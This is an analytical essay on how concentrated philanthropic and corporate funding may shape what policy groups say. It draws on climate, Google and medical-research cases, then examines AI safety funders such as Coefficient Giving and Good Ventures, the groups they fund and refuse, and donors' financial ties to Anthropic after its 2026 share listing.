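Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, gathered everything that 164 organisations sceptical of climate change wrote about it from 1993 to 2013, 40,785 texts in total. *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) records whether each organisation received money from ExxonMobil or from the family foundations linked to Koch Industries, an oil and manufacturing conglomerate. Farrell calls this corporate funding, although the Koch money came through foundations.

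According to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, Farrell's companion paper on what the groups wrote found that the 84 groups with money from either donor were far more likely to argue that carbon dioxide is good for the planet, and somewhat more likely to blame warming on natural cycles. Funding made little difference to what groups wrote about cap and trade or how often they attacked Al Gore.

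The lack of a difference on cap and trade is a little surprising if the donors were shaping the message, because a cap on emissions would have cost them money directly. Perhaps every group in the sample already opposed it. DeSmog also concedes that the donors may have chosen groups that already viewed carbon dioxide favorably.

Farrell also found that funded groups were more central to the network of shared board members, staff and advisers, but the amount they received made no difference. If donors were buying influence in proportion to what they paid, larger grants should have made groups more central. Farrell interprets this to mean that a grant from either donor signalled entry to an inner circle, where people exchange ideas as well as money. A group could pick up new arguments there without any donor asking for them.

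A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, compared think tanks' specific claims with their funding from ten leading donors, including funds that conceal where their money comes from. Gaps in the funding records left only 14 observations, far too few to tell whether donors changed what think tanks said or funded those that already said it.

### Google and New America

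New America, a Washington think tank, had received $21 million from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, according to The Intercept (2017). Its Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, campaigned against monopolies. When the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. The statement temporarily disappeared from New America's website. Within days Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's head, told Lynn that his team would have to leave, and she dismissed him in August.

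The two sides disagree about why Lynn's team was removed. Lynn wrote to Slaughter at the time that the reason was Google's reaction to the statement. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports that Sarah Miller, a member of his team, said Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Schmidt. In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the removal "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's lack of openness and collegiality. She also noted that Open Markets had been at New America for more than ten years, so Google already knew its views. That is a fair point, since a think tank that simply obeyed its donor would probably not have kept such a critic for a decade.

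The emails from a year earlier are better evidence. In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked monopolies. Slaughter, who was trying to expand New America's relationship with Google, complained to Lynn that colleagues and Google had not had enough warning. She told him to "THINK" about how he was putting other people's funding at risk. Warren had first planned to give the speech at New America's own annual conference, but Lynn had discouraged this because it might make New America's leaders uncomfortable.

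So both of them were adjusting to what Google might do, regardless of what it did in 2017. A donor can have this effect without making a threat, and perhaps without knowing it. A record of grants and public statements would show only that New America took Google's money and hosted one of its critics, so New America would look completely independent.

The departure also shows how an organisation's position can change without any of its staff changing their views. After Open Markets left, New America's published work was likely to be less critical of Google, even if everyone who remained wrote as before.

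### Donors with convictions instead of products

Most of this evidence concerns companies whose sales depend on the findings, such as makers of drugs or soft drinks. Philanthropists who fund work on AI risk have no such product to sell, though some own shares in AI companies, which is a separate problem. The lack of a product is not enough to rule out applying the evidence about industry to philanthropists.

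But the medical studies can't show that philanthropic money is neutral, because their baseline for judging industry funding includes research that charities paid for. If charities tilted research towards their own convictions, these comparisons wouldn't reveal it. Cochrane compared manufacturers' studies with studies that had any other source of sponsorship. In the research on artificial sweeteners, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* grouped governments and private nonprofits together, and found favourable results in one of the ten reviews they had sponsored, against three of the four sponsored by sweetener companies.

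Some evidence suggests that the effect of funding depends on the sponsor's motives. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, and found smaller benefits in the industry-sponsored ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. One plausible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so exaggerated results would cost it money. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could just about be due to chance.

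A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe should want to know which policies work, because a useless law would waste the donor's money and leave the danger in place. The Gates Foundation, for example, let RAND publish a damaging evaluation of its teacher programme. The argument is much weaker for research on whether the danger is as large as the donor believes. Someone who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars because AI might be catastrophic may be less pleased to learn that the danger is small than to learn that one safety policy works better than another. Unlike a company, a donor who is wrong about the danger also has no falling sales to reveal the mistake.

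Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the bias might lie instead with the independent researchers, who could be prejudiced against sugary drinks. They argued that the two interests differ in kind, because the food industry wants to sell food, while researchers want knowledge or, at worst, a better career. They added that the largest and best trials had since supported the link between sugary drinks and weight gain.

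Their reply is persuasive about soft drinks, but it assumes that a researcher's career does not depend on reaching a particular conclusion. That assumption might not hold in a field with one dominant funder. A young analyst who wants to stay in AI safety policy has a financial reason to hold views that Coefficient Giving finds sensible, even if everyone there is sincere.

A better reason to treat convictions differently from funding is that everybody has them, so a journal can find a reviewer who has never taken money from Coca-Cola but can't find one who has no opinions. People's convictions also differ, so the errors they cause partly cancel out, whereas all soft drink companies want much the same answer.

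Errors in funded research cancel out more when a field has many independent funders. Suppose each funder's convictions push its research away from the truth by a similar amount, in directions unrelated to the others'. With eleven equal funders, roughly the concentration found earlier in climate funding, the typical error in the combined research would be about 30% of a single funder's. With two, roughly the concentration in AI safety funding, it would be about 71%. If the funders also share a philosophy, as many in AI safety do, even less of the error will cancel.

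The findings on advocacy probably apply to philanthropists better than the findings on drug trials do. Hiding an unfavourable trial makes sense mainly for someone with a product to protect. But a charity that hopes for another grant has the same reason to please its donor whether the donor is defending a product or a belief. The Garland Fund had nothing to sell when it pressed the NAACP towards education in the 1920s. Donors' motives affect how hard they push, and many philanthropists try not to push at all, but Slaughter's emails suggest that grantees may hold back even when donors don't push.

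Philanthropic grants can also make up a much larger share of a group's budget than corporate donations do. *Hall of Mirrors*, by Bertrand and colleagues, gives the example of Bank of America, which donated $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a housing and credit charity, the year before both argued for looser mortgage rules. The paper does not allege any deception. Coefficient Giving's grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was more than 70 times as large, so grants in AI policy could have larger effects than those in *Hall of Mirrors*.

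Researchers could test this with the same method by collecting AI policy groups' comments to regulators, measuring how close they are to what the main funders have published, and checking whether the similarity rises after a grant. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 6% of a standard deviation, a simple comparison would need about 4,200 funded cases and as many unfunded ones. With 50 of each, it could reliably detect only a shift of more than half a standard deviation, about nine times as large. Finding no effect in a sample that small would be weak evidence that the groups were independent.

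## What AI safety funders support, and what advocates ask for

Knowing what funders look for before they award grants helps in judging whether the grants change what AI policy groups say. Coefficient Giving set out its criteria in an open call for AI governance projects, which it closed in January 2026.

### From first enquiry to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six topics:

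- technical work that supports regulation, such as tests of dangerous abilities in AI models, security standards and ways to track computing power
- government policies, developed in enough detail for officials to adopt
- policies for leading AI companies, such as outside audits, incident reports and "red lines" at which a company would stop scaling up its models
- international agreements
- law, including liability and antitrust
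- research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and how soon

Work on other AI problems, such as biased hiring software, was eligible only if it was also likely to matter a great deal for catastrophic risk.

Applicants began with a form designed to take no more than an hour. Staff judged it mainly on whether the plan could plausibly make a catastrophe less likely, the applicant's track record, and how good the applicant's judgment seemed. Those who passed wrote a full proposal. If that went well, an investigator discussed the plan with them and they could revise it. A funder could influence a group at this stage without leaving a public trace, because outsiders would see at most the final version.

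If the investigator still likes the plan, senior staff review it. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to an outside partner, usually Good Ventures, and nearly every grant that gets this far is paid. The process has recently become much faster, and now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

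First grants are usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. A group that wants more funding goes through another investigation, which Open Philanthropy described as similar to the first but more focused on progress since the last grant. A new think tank may therefore have to consider its next application within months of opening.

General support is harder to get than project funding, and Coefficient Giving expects groups that receive it to plan work similar to their past successes. This limits the funder's influence in one way, since it pays groups to continue what they already do well. But a group that decides its old approach was wrong may have to accept a restricted grant instead of general support, just when it most needs room to experiment.

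Coefficient Giving closed the call so that its staff could spend more time looking for projects themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they explain that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy advocacy in important but neglected countries as one such gap. Founders who answer such an appeal may sincerely share the funder's views, but the funder has helped choose their group's purpose before the group has any staff.

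### Audits and chip controls, or a pause

Coefficient Giving's policy grantees tend to work on evaluations, transparency, chip controls and technical standards. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), for example, describes its support for two think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Center for New American Security, which have explored how chips themselves could enforce rules and how companies could stop thieves from copying advanced models. PauseAI US, a small protest and lobbying group, wants "a global Pause on frontier AI development", according to *PauseAI US*, its page on the fundraising site Manifund.

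The table compares several groups using their own documents and public grant records. The budgets in the last two rows come from donation appeals by the groups' directors, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wrote *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

| Group | Money | Demands or main work |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5m over two years from Coefficient Giving | Standards, controls on computing power, international agreements |
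| Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 from Good Ventures; $777,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Research and advocacy on AI safety policy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Chip security |
| Future of Life Institute | Its own endowment; spent $17m in 2024 | A halt to superintelligence |
| Center for AI Policy | Needed $1.6m a year; closed in 2025 | Compulsory audits, with power to block unsafe models |
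| PauseAI US | Budget of $440,000 | A global pause |

These records are incomplete. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* shows that staff decide case by case whether to publish a grant, so a group missing from the list may still have received money.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't fit the pattern, because it is rich and still wants one of the strictest rules. Thanks to Buterin's gift, it doesn't need to please a grantmaker, so its position is what we would expect if dependence on funders made other groups more cautious. But it is only one case, and its leaders may have held strong views all along.

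The two kinds of demand are also closer than they sound. Coefficient Giving's call invites work on red lines, and a company that crossed one would have to stop. The main difference is that a red line lets a company continue until a test shows danger, while a pause makes it wait until someone shows that continuing is safe. The Future of Life Institute's grant record *PauseAI US* (2026) summarizes the case for a pause as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

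The way funders select applicants could produce most of the divide between what funders support and what advocates ask for, even if funders never considered which policies applicants wanted. Coefficient Giving prefers research projects with a clear scope, an experienced leader and an established institution behind them. Protest groups seldom have all three. A hypothetical funder that ignores applicants' views on a pause might still approve half of the research institutes that apply and only a tenth of the campaign groups.

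| | Research institutes | Campaign groups | Share that want a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 40, of which 4 want a pause | 40, of which 20 want a pause | 30% |
| Funded | 20, of which 2 want a pause | 4, of which 2 want a pause | 17% |
| Refused | 20, of which 2 want a pause | 36, of which 18 want a pause | 36% |

Support for a pause is twice as common among the groups the funder refused, though the funder treated supporters and opponents alike. A fair test would compare institutes with institutes and campaigners with campaigners, and in this example the gap would then disappear. If it remained in real data, the funder would probably be choosing groups for their views, or the groups would be adjusting their views to suit the funder.

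Direct advocacy of any kind gets little AI safety funding. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy, who have an obvious interest in the question, estimate its share at between 1% and 15%. Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, gave the funder's reasons in late 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that his organisation was very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them, so it had mostly paid to train people and to produce basic knowledge. He added that its grantees often disagree and sometimes campaign for nearly opposite policies.

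### The limits of Good Ventures' support

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few small areas that together received less than 5% of its grants. It said that working in so many fields had overextended its leaders. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, which did not reflect the value of the work. One topic it declined to fund was whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

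A 5% cut can wipe out a small field that has no other large donor. Moskovitz explained the decision in a public discussion with critics, saying that grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and that he didn't want to keep defending work he wasn't convinced by. When one critic described the mood among Open Philanthropy's staff, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect there, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely admit this, so it is good evidence that a funder can make people cautious by accident. But his admission concerns the people who recommend grants, and we can't assume that grantees reacted in the same way.

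Good Ventures was also reluctant to fund some conservative work on AI policy. Critics alleged that it would fund nothing even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz is active in Democratic politics. Muehlhauser replied that this was far from true, but confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy". He also said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but that good proposals were scarce.

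The Good Ventures grant to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation is evidence for him against the stronger allegation. But the grant record is undated, so it can't show that Good Ventures was still making such grants after 2024.

The fuzzy boundaries may partly explain the shortage of good proposals. Suppose a think tank receives $2 million a year from Good Ventures, and a conservative donor offers it $150,000 for a project with Republican lawmakers. If its director thinks there is a 10% chance that the project would cost it the larger grant, the expected loss is $200,000, so turning down the offer makes financial sense. But the real chance could be zero, in which case Good Ventures would have changed the think tank's work without refusing anything, and Muehlhauser would see one fewer proposal. A clear public statement of what Good Ventures won't fund would probably do less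 damage than a vague one.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, as well as research on the moral status of AI systems. The next day, in its appeal for more funders, it still gave conservative policy groups as an example of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures. Case-by-case decisions let more groups apply, but a cautious director still can't tell in advance which work is ruled out.

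### The Center for AI Policy and PauseAI US

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress to pass a law it had designed. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to pay for private audits, and a small government office could block a system if it considered the audit inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The centre wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, but did not call for one.

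The Center for AI Policy's staff held 406 meetings in Congress in under two years. In 2024, some donors promised it six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one month. It soon wound down, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

The centre's demands don't explain the refusals well. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published his own tentative ideas for US policy, which Lizka (2023) reposted in full in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. They included licences for the most advanced models, compulsory testing, tracking of chips, clearer liability and a way to shut down dangerous training runs quickly. The centre's law included many of the same measures. It would be odd for Open Philanthropy to reject a group simply for wanting what its own head of AI policy had suggested.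 However, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) notes that Muehlhauser was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, and Washington had become less friendly to regulation by 2025.

Green-Lowe names eight funders and donors that turned the centre down, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and says none offered a specific criticism. Some said that other projects looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the centre was not worth funding. A former employee later conceded that the centre had hired too quickly and that two founding members had left early. People who knew the funders told the same employee that the centre's own shortcomings were the main problem.

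Those shortcomings may well justify the refusals. But eight refusals are weaker evidence against a group if the funders all listened to the same people. If a good group has a 30% chance of getting a grant from each funder, eight independent funders will all refuse it only about 6% of the time, but eight that follow one person's opinion will all refuse it 70% of the time. In a small field, a rumour can therefore force a good group to close even when no funder objects to its policies.

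In a more serious accusation, Elmore of PauseAI US says that Open Philanthropy gave "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, and that its real motive was to serve the interests of Anthropic, the AI company. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic do have ties, but Elmore's post offers no documents or witnesses to support the claim about motive.

Muehlhauser's comments from late 2024 suggest other reasons, though they don't address Elmore's case. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees and that most outside guesses about its reasons are wrong. He also called the companies' safety precautions inadequate. Several grantees, he said, regularly criticise the companies, and some propose rules that nearly all the companies oppose. He thinks most concrete policy progress comes from work behind the scenes, and a funder who believes that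 has a reason to turn down a protest group regardless of its demands.

Open Philanthropy would be expected to refuse PauseAI US whether it objected to the group's demand for a pause or to its methods, so the refusal alone isn't evidence for either explanation. A better test would compare a quiet research group that favours a pause with a noisy campaign group that wants only audits. If Open Philanthropy funded the campaign group and refused the research group, the demand would seem to be the problem. Open Philanthropy refused the Center for AI Policy, which was fairly close to the noisy campaign group in this comparison. That slightly favours the explanation based on methods, though the centre's management problems make it an imperfect test.

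PauseAI US has survived without Open Philanthropy's money. One donor gave it $90,000 through Manifund, and in May 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $200,000, nearly half the annual budget that Elmore had described. But PauseAI US had only three staff when Elmore wrote, and was seeking $1 million for 2026. Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund it probably did more to reduce the prominence of the call for a pause than to keep people from hearing it.

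### A shared culture and its critics

A funder can also narrow a debate by supporting many groups that disagree about policy but otherwise think alike. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made this complaint in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 *Science* editorial. Campos and Schiff quote their description of the field as a "near-monoculture". Lazar and Nelson objected to treating safety as mainly a technical problem and argued that no single group of experts should decide which risks count.

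In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described how such a culture sustains itself. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that each recruits people or produces knowledge that supports the others. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from the same community, enter a competition it judges and then publish research its members cite. Nobody needs to enforce an opinion, because people who don't share the basic outlook tend to leave early or never join.

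This outlook predates the big grants. Campos and Schiff trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, both of which were working on AI risk years before Good Ventures existed. They attribute the "monoculture" charge partly to the influence of the rationalists, who prize systematic, quantitative reasoning and developed many of their ideas on a single blog, LessWrong. Funders mainly selected an existing culture and enabled it to grow. That growth matters because a young researcher can now go from a first course to a senior job without ever working for anyone outside that culture.

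Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes a related point about the groups that check AI companies' safety claims. Many of their staff share a worldview with employees of the companies, and donations from those employees could make it more dominant. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

Funders can reasonably reply that they also support their critics. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Its call for proposals also welcomed research on how strong the evidence for the risks is, and arguments that a proposed policy was unwise. A sceptic could therefore get money to dispute the risks or the policies, but it would have been much harder to get money to study other questions, because the call required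 work to matter for catastrophic risk.

This leads to the further accusation that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms or promoted AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

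This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. But reading a few headlines is different from years of campaigning, and a person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a congressional committee can hold hearings on both. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how lawmakers spend their time. Governments had not ignored present harms when the field was smaller. Campos and Schiff report that official AI strategies very commonly included large sections on ethics.

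Funding for AI risk is even less likely to crowd out donations for work on problems like biased software. If Good Ventures had never heard of AI risk, it would probably have spent the money on malaria nets or hen welfare campaigns instead, not on biased software. Competition for staff is a more plausible problem, because a policy graduate who takes a well-paid fellowship on catastrophic risk can't also spend that year working on algorithmic discrimination.

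### Coefficient Giving's case for other funders

Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. In its October 2025 appeal, it acknowledged that much of the field's funding was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example of a blind spot, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller, independent fund had already been paying for some of that work.

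Coefficient Giving also argued that the source of money matters more in policy than in work such as delivering medicines. A conservative group is more persuasive if its donors are recognisably conservative, and a group that works on European law benefits from European donors. Coefficient Giving estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety work that Good Ventures still funds. It was asking for money at the time, so its estimate may be too high. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Good Ventures' limits exclude some of the best projects in the field.

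New donors may not bring new opinions. Coefficient Giving offers to build a portfolio of grants for anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year, and a donor who accepts its suggestions adds money but little independent judgment. Muehlhauser says the donors his team advises turn down most of its recommendations, which is reassuring, but they are still choosing from a list that the dominant funder drew up.

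Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees now want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their money. A group at that limit can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures for each extra dollar it raises elsewhere. If its other donors withdraw $300,000, it must also give up about $300,000 from Good Ventures or rely on it for more than half of its money. This limit gives the group's smaller donors more power over it, because each controls about twice as much of its budget as they give.

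## Donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies

Much of the new money that could make AI safety groups less reliant on Good Ventures comes from shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were themselves early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such donors have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal tie that could sway their judgment, whether or not it does. Public documents establish most of these ties, but it is much harder to show that they have changed what anybody says about Anthropic.

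### Grants, investments and a marriage

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, so the grant bought no shares, but it gave Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

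In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million that May. Moskovitz took part in the round and also became a board observer, a role that allows him to attend meetings but not vote.

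Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving was a voting member of Anthropic's board until May 2024, when Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy. He was therefore a director in 2023, when, according to Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause. Directors owe legal duties to their company, so his board seat was a more serious conflict of interest than a friendship or a shared outlook. But the licensing and shutdown rules he suggested in April 2023 would have bound Anthropic too, and a director protecting the company would have had little reason to suggest them.

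Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Transformer reports that he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and led the work on the February 2026 version of its main safety policy. Joe Carlsmith joined later in 2025. He had led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and the answers helped decide where the money went. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he describes his new job as helping to design Claude's character.

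One would expect these moves if the funder and the company recruit from the same small group of people worried about AI. The moves also mean a think tank that attacks Anthropic may be attacking its grantmaker's former colleagues, and perhaps a future employer of its own staff.

### The Moskovitz stake

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling them. According to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The article says only that the stake would now be worth billions.

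According to a widely shared claim, Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic grew from $500 million to over $7 billion. That growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million was about 0.8% of the company. Anthropic was worth around $1.1 trillion after it listed its shares in November 2026, and 0.8% of that is nearly $9 billion. Anthropic has issued new shares since 2025, which reduces earlier holders' percentages and would bring the figure closer to $7 billion.

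This shows only that the two figures are consistent with each other. The couple haven't confirmed either figure or said that Good Ventures owns the shares, and outsiders can't look for the shares in a tax return without knowing whose return to read. The claim is a fair guess about the size of the holding, but it doesn't establish who owns it.

If the nonprofit funds AI safety work, its grantees can expect more money when Anthropic's share price rises, even though Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing. AI policy groups have a much weaker tie to the share price if the nonprofit funds only malaria nets.

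The couple also have a smaller commercial link to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) identifies Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded, as an Anthropic partner.

### Pledges worth more than the whole field

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It initially raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The price closed near $97 that day, fell to $85 the next afternoon, and had reached $112.71 by the morning of December 2. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports the latest jump.

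Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each holds about 239 million shares. The company separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The values below are calculated from the share prices, assuming that $85 a share values the company at $1.1 trillion.

| Pledge | Shares | Value at $85 (November 20) | Value at $112.71 (December 2) |
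|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% | 1.34bn | $114bn | $151bn |
| Public benefit fund's 5% | about 650m | $55bn | $73bn |

The founders' pledge rose in value by about $37 billion in those twelve days, around twenty times the $1.8 billion or so that the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026.

Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that the founders' pledges are voluntary and not legally binding. Nobody knows how much of the money will reach AI safety, but even a small fraction would greatly change the field's funding. If the founders gave away 1% of the pledged shares each year, at the November 20 price, and all of it went to AI safety, they would supply about 39% of the field's total funding, including their own gifts. If only a quarter of it went to AI safety, they would supply about 14%. They already have cash, since each founder sold about $280 million of shares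 in the offering.

Thousands of employees may also give. Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), so an employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million to a charity. About half of the staff take part in donation matching. However, many insiders can't sell their shares yet, because lock-ups bar sales for a period after the listing.

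The public benefit fund differs from other donors because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the board did so after the first rise, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of the company and more than double in value. Large donations to nonprofits are one suggested use of the fund. A policy group that accepted one would be taking money from the company it hopes to see regulated, with no independent foundation in between.

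Anthropic promises that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That promise doesn't cover the rest of the company, which has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety laws.

Charities that already own Anthropic shares have limited power over the company. Two of them signed irrevocable proxies that gave Dario Amodei their votes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Both profit when the company grows but can't vote for it to slow down. Their votes would probably have made little difference, since the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can choose most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

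In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a hostile account of the donors whom the listing made rich, Shultz (2026) calls Anthropic the first dedicated frontier AI company to go public. OpenAI had not listed its shares by late November. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson values at about $130 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, the valuation at which investors bought shares in October 2025, so Olson's figure is probably too low now.

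The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, so it is closer to the company than Good Ventures has ever been to Anthropic. A grantee that criticised OpenAI would be criticising a company its own funder controls.

### What a fall in the share price does to grants

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in assets and gives away 5% of them each year, roughly the minimum US law requires of private foundations. Its grants total $500 million a year. If some of its assets are shares in one company and the share price halves, its grants fall as follows:

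| Share of assets in the company | Assets after the fall | Yearly grants | Change in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.5bn | $475m | −5% |
| 25% | $8.75bn | $438m | −12.5% |
| 50% | $7.5bn | $375m | −25% |
| 80% | $6bn | $300m | −40% |

When an AI company's share price falls, the percentage cut in a foundation's grant budget is the share of its assets in the company multiplied by the percentage fall in the price. The money for new grants can fall by a much larger percentage, because foundations promise some grants years ahead. If a foundation with a $500 million annual budget held half its assets in the company and the share price halved, its budget would fall by 25%, to $375 million. If it had already promised $250 million for the year, its budget for new grants would drop by half, from $250 million to $125 million.

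Moskovitz and Tuna's exposure depends on the unconfirmed $7 billion figure for the Anthropic shares. In March 2026, Transformer put Moskovitz's own wealth at roughly $10 billion. If both figures are right, the shares make up about 40% of the combined total, and halving their price would cut that total by a fifth. The true share would be lower once Good Ventures' existing assets are included. A donor can also avoid most of the risk by selling the shares and buying other assets.

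By the same arithmetic, even a sincere funder has a conflict of interest. If a proposed licensing law would lower Anthropic's price by 10%, the foundation with half of its $10 billion in Anthropic would lose $500 million, and with it $25 million of grants every year. Its staff might care only about saving lives and still hesitate to support the law, because $25 million buys a lot of malaria nets. They should support it if they think it would do more good than those grants, but the prospect of losing the grants gives them a respectable reason to look for flaws in the law.

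A donor with a stake in an AI company can also benefit from some regulation. A law requiring outside audits would cost Anthropic little if it already paid for them, and could cost a less careful rival much more. A long pause, by contrast, would threaten the growth that investors are paying for. A funder with Anthropic shares therefore has a financial reason to prefer audits to a pause, and Coefficient Giving's grants roughly fit that pattern. But Coefficient Giving's preference for established research institutes over protest groups could produce the same pattern even if no shares were involved.

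Shared exposure to AI companies also makes the field's funding less diverse than a list of donors suggests. Suppose a think tank has two equal funders, each with a 30% chance of cutting its grant next year. If they decide for unrelated reasons, the chance that both cut is 9%. If both would cut only in response to the same crash in AI shares, the chance is 30%. A group that replaces half of its Good Ventures money with donations from Anthropic employees gains a second opinion on its work, but perhaps little protection from a fall in the market.

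### Whether funded groups spare Anthropic

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to lead the opposition to those companies. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety, which has been campaigning against Anthropic.

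Critics within effective altruism say that the movement persuaded talented people that AI was dangerous, and that some of them joined Anthropic to make AI safer. Those employees grew rich from their shares and now give to groups they know and trust, including some that judge Anthropic's safety. Their giving can shape advocacy without any donor making threats. Employees who believe that careful companies should stay at the frontier will naturally choose groups that help such companies be careful, and groups that want all AI companies to stop will grow more slowly.

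One commenter quoted by Transformer expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky has acknowledged part of the problem, writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety work. The company's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer that owns no shares may still hope for a gift from someone who does.

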